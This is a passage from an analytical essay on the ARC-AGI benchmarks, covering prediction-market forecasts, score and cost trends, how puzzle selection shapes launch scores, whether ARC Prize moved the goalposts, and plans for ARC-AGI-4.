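Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, but Greenblatt pointed out that this figure came from the easier training puzzles. Nobody had published a human score for the public evaluation set, and Greenblatt guessed that typical online workers would score about 70% on it. LeGris and colleagues later measured 64.2% with three attempts.

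Greenblatt also thought the forecasts mattered for policy. According to Greenblatt, Knoop opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because he believed language models would not scale. That objection to the bill depended on the forecast being right.

### What the bettors missed

One common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 54% market price for 2025 scores 0.29 and the 45% price for 2026 scores 0.30, both worse than always answering 50%.

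The 2025 bettors' mistake was understandable. One bought at a market probability of 54% after reading Akyürek and colleagues' paper on test-time training, which reported a score of 61.9% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. But in March 2025 ARC Prize moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2, where the same kind of system scored about 3%.

The market's probability for 2026 changed little in response to events. It was 45% in February 2025, 55% on Manifold in December 2025, and 45% again in June 2026. By then ARC Prize's contest rules guaranteed the grand prize to the year's top score, even if it was below 85%. Bettors may have overlooked this rule or followed the market's own description, which still required 85%. The market was also small, with 45 traders in February 2025. At that time, Manifold listed an almost identical question, about whether the prize would be claimed by the end of 2026, at 63%.

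### Engineering, new ideas and mathematical proofs

Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the accuracy gap was mostly an engineering problem. At the time, the best contest entry had scored 24% and the best commercial system about 54%. Within a month, a commercial model had scored 84.6%. One would expect this kind of progress from engineering, although companies disclose too little for anyone to rule out that a new idea contributed.

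ARC Prize expected cost to be the harder problem, but it fell almost as fast. Chen's entry had to run on about $0.42 per puzzle, less than a seventieth of what Poetiq's harness had cost a year earlier, when it scored 54%. If Chen's solver turns out to contain a new scientific idea, ARC Prize will have been right that one was needed but too pessimistic about how soon it would come. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the average person for four cents a puzzle, which suggests that ordinary improvements explain much of the drop in cost.

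The remark about science fiction is harder to judge. Later in 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Faisal reports that ARC Prize takes this to mean AI can now exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalized them. ARC Prize also says the proofs drew on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration.

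Part of that interpretation is sound. People had stated both problems precisely, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. This matches what Chollet and colleagues had said in January, that AI could reliably automate a task if the training data held enough knowledge of the field and there was a way to check the work. They also expected early cases of AI producing new scientific knowledge in such fields. The proofs therefore fit their general account, though not necessarily the line about science fiction.

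The word "exhaustively" is less convincing. Even on small grids, Wind's brute-force search could go only four steps deep. A proof of a major conjecture takes far more steps, with far more options at each one, so no computer could find it by trying everything. The system has to recognize which directions are promising, and Mitchell has argued that abstraction provides this ability.

Mathematicians will need time to judge whether the proofs are paradigm-shifting. Proving someone else's conjecture doesn't by itself change how a field thinks, but the methods might. Chollet and colleagues also required the adaptation to be "highly efficient", without saying how efficient. Even so, the phrase "firmly within the realm of science fiction" was too confident for the start of 2026.

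### How long each version lasted

The table compares the three versions by the first score of at least 50% on hidden puzzles or games, counting only tests that ARC Prize ran or verified. Each score is dated by its announcement, and most of the dates come from ARC Prize's list of posts.

| Version | Released | First 50% announced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 6, 2024 | About 61 months |
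| ARC-AGI-2 | March 24, 2025 | By December 5, 2025 | At most 8.4 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 25, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 5.3 months |

An advantage of a 50% threshold is that Astra passed it on ARC-AGI-3 with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. With a threshold of 85%, ARC-AGI-1 still lasted about 61 months and ARC-AGI-2 no more than 19. ARC-AGI-3 lasted 5.3 months with the Provider Adapter, but no model had reached 85% with the Standard harness by early December 2026.

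The table may exaggerate how much AI progress has sped up, because ARC-AGI-1 had little money or attention behind it for most of its five years. Knoop told Patel that very few of the people he had asked about the test knew it existed. After the million-dollar contest launched in June 2024, ARC-AGI-1 lasted just under six months, about as long as ARC-AGI-3.

Neglect only partly explains why the first version lasted 61 months. People tried GPT-3 on the public puzzles in 2020, and it scored zero. Chollet also said that the big companies had tried ARC but hadn't published their results because the scores were bad. A larger prize in 2021 might therefore have changed little. The second count does show that the industry was already paying attention to ARC when the later versions were beaten, so the drop from 61 months to 5 overstates how much faster the technology improved.

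### Why a new version starts with low scores

Suppose designers invent 1,000 puzzles. People can solve nearly all of them, and the best model solves 700. The designers want a test that is easy for people and hard for AI, so they keep only the 300 puzzles that the model failed. The model now scores 0% on the new test, even though it solved 70% of the original puzzles. A weaker model that could solve only 200 of the original puzzles, all of them among the 700, would also score 0%.

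A year later, a better model solves the same 700 puzzles and 270 of the other 300. The score on the full collection rises from 70% to 97%, while the score on the published test, which contains only those 300 puzzles, rises from 0% to 90%. Both the initial failure and the sudden success come largely from how the designers chose the puzzles.

ARC Prize filtered its tests less strictly, mainly removing puzzles and games that brute force could beat, but its aim was the same. Chollet and colleagues say they repeatedly revise the test in response to AI progress, and The Decoder attributed AI models' launch scores below 1% to a design that "strips away their biggest advantages."

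A low launch score still shows that there are tasks ordinary people can do and current models can't. It doesn't show how common those tasks are or how long the gap will last. It would help to know what share of candidate tasks the designers discarded because AI could already do them. If that share rises with each version, the gap is closing, even if models score near zero on every version at launch.

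ARC-AGI-1 is a partial exception. Chollet designed it in 2019 to resist memorization, before large language models were important, so he could not have chosen its puzzles to defeat GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 5% score was therefore better evidence of a general weakness than models' launch scores on the later versions, although that weakness also proved temporary.

A low score is also a poor guide to what a model can do elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether loops can cover every edge of certain networks exactly twice.

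### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

Patel put a version of this charge to Chollet in 2024, saying that when models do deal with something new, "then you just call it interpolation." Chollet answered that interpolation can't handle every kind of novelty, because if it could, language models would already be AGI. This argument shows that the models had limits, which Patel accepted, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a model has interpolated or reasoned in a particular case.

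The charge is weaker when applied to the replacement of the tests. Chollet announced a successor to ARC-AGI-1 in 2022, when the best score was about 31% and no language model was close to it. In June 2024 he told Patel that the new version would come later that year, though it came about three months late. The reasons he gave were unrelated to any defeat of the test: some puzzles repeated one another, and some might resemble things already online. He also said that a solution would probably be "a huge milestone" but not necessarily AGI in itself. ARC Prize took the same position after Astra's near-perfect score.

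Chollet had also told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to a truly new task. He later wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models." He had not said how many cases would be enough, but he did respond to the kind of evidence he had asked for.

Knoop's statements are harder to reconcile. He told Patel that ARC Prize would repeat the contest every year "until we get 85%." Instead, it switched to harder puzzles when the best entry had scored 55.5%. ARC Prize did move the target for contestants and bettors who had been aiming at 85% on ARC-AGI-1, though anyone who listened to the whole interview had heard that a new version was planned. In 2026 it moved the target in the other direction by promising the prize to the top score, whatever it was.

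Knoop also said that the longer ARC went unbeaten, the stronger the argument would be that progress had stalled and new ideas were necessary. If years of failure would have been evidence that progress had stalled, success within six months was evidence that it hadn't. It is consistent to treat a test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient, but that is a standard for judging a single system. Knoop drew a conclusion about the whole field from the failures.

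The skeptics also had concerns about different methods. Chollet told Patel that giving a language model a code interpreter was "legitimate", but that generating so many puzzles that some overlapped with the hidden ones would be cheating. Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, asked how much brute-force computation a method like Greenblatt's could use before it violated the spirit of the challenge, which was to find methods that would advance AI more generally. ARC Prize later gave first place in the 2025 contest to NVARC, which had trained heavily on artificial puzzles. A skeptic who shared both concerns could have dismissed nearly every high score since 2024.

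### ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize was planning another version before Astra succeeded. TBPN's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, says that ARC Prize intended to release a new version each year, up to a fifth.

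Invention will be harder to score than puzzles or games. Every earlier version has a correct grid or a winning position, and ARC Prize acknowledges that even the games of ARC-AGI-3 have closed-ended goals. A new idea has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether it is good and whether it is new to the model. Outsiders can't check that it is new to the model without seeing the training data.

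The topic of ARC-AGI-4 may also conflict with the series' main principle. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI." Regular people don't often come up with new ideas on demand. The benchmark will keep to the principle if ordinary volunteers can do its tasks. If only exceptional people can, low AI scores would no longer show a gap between machines and ordinary human intelligence, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.
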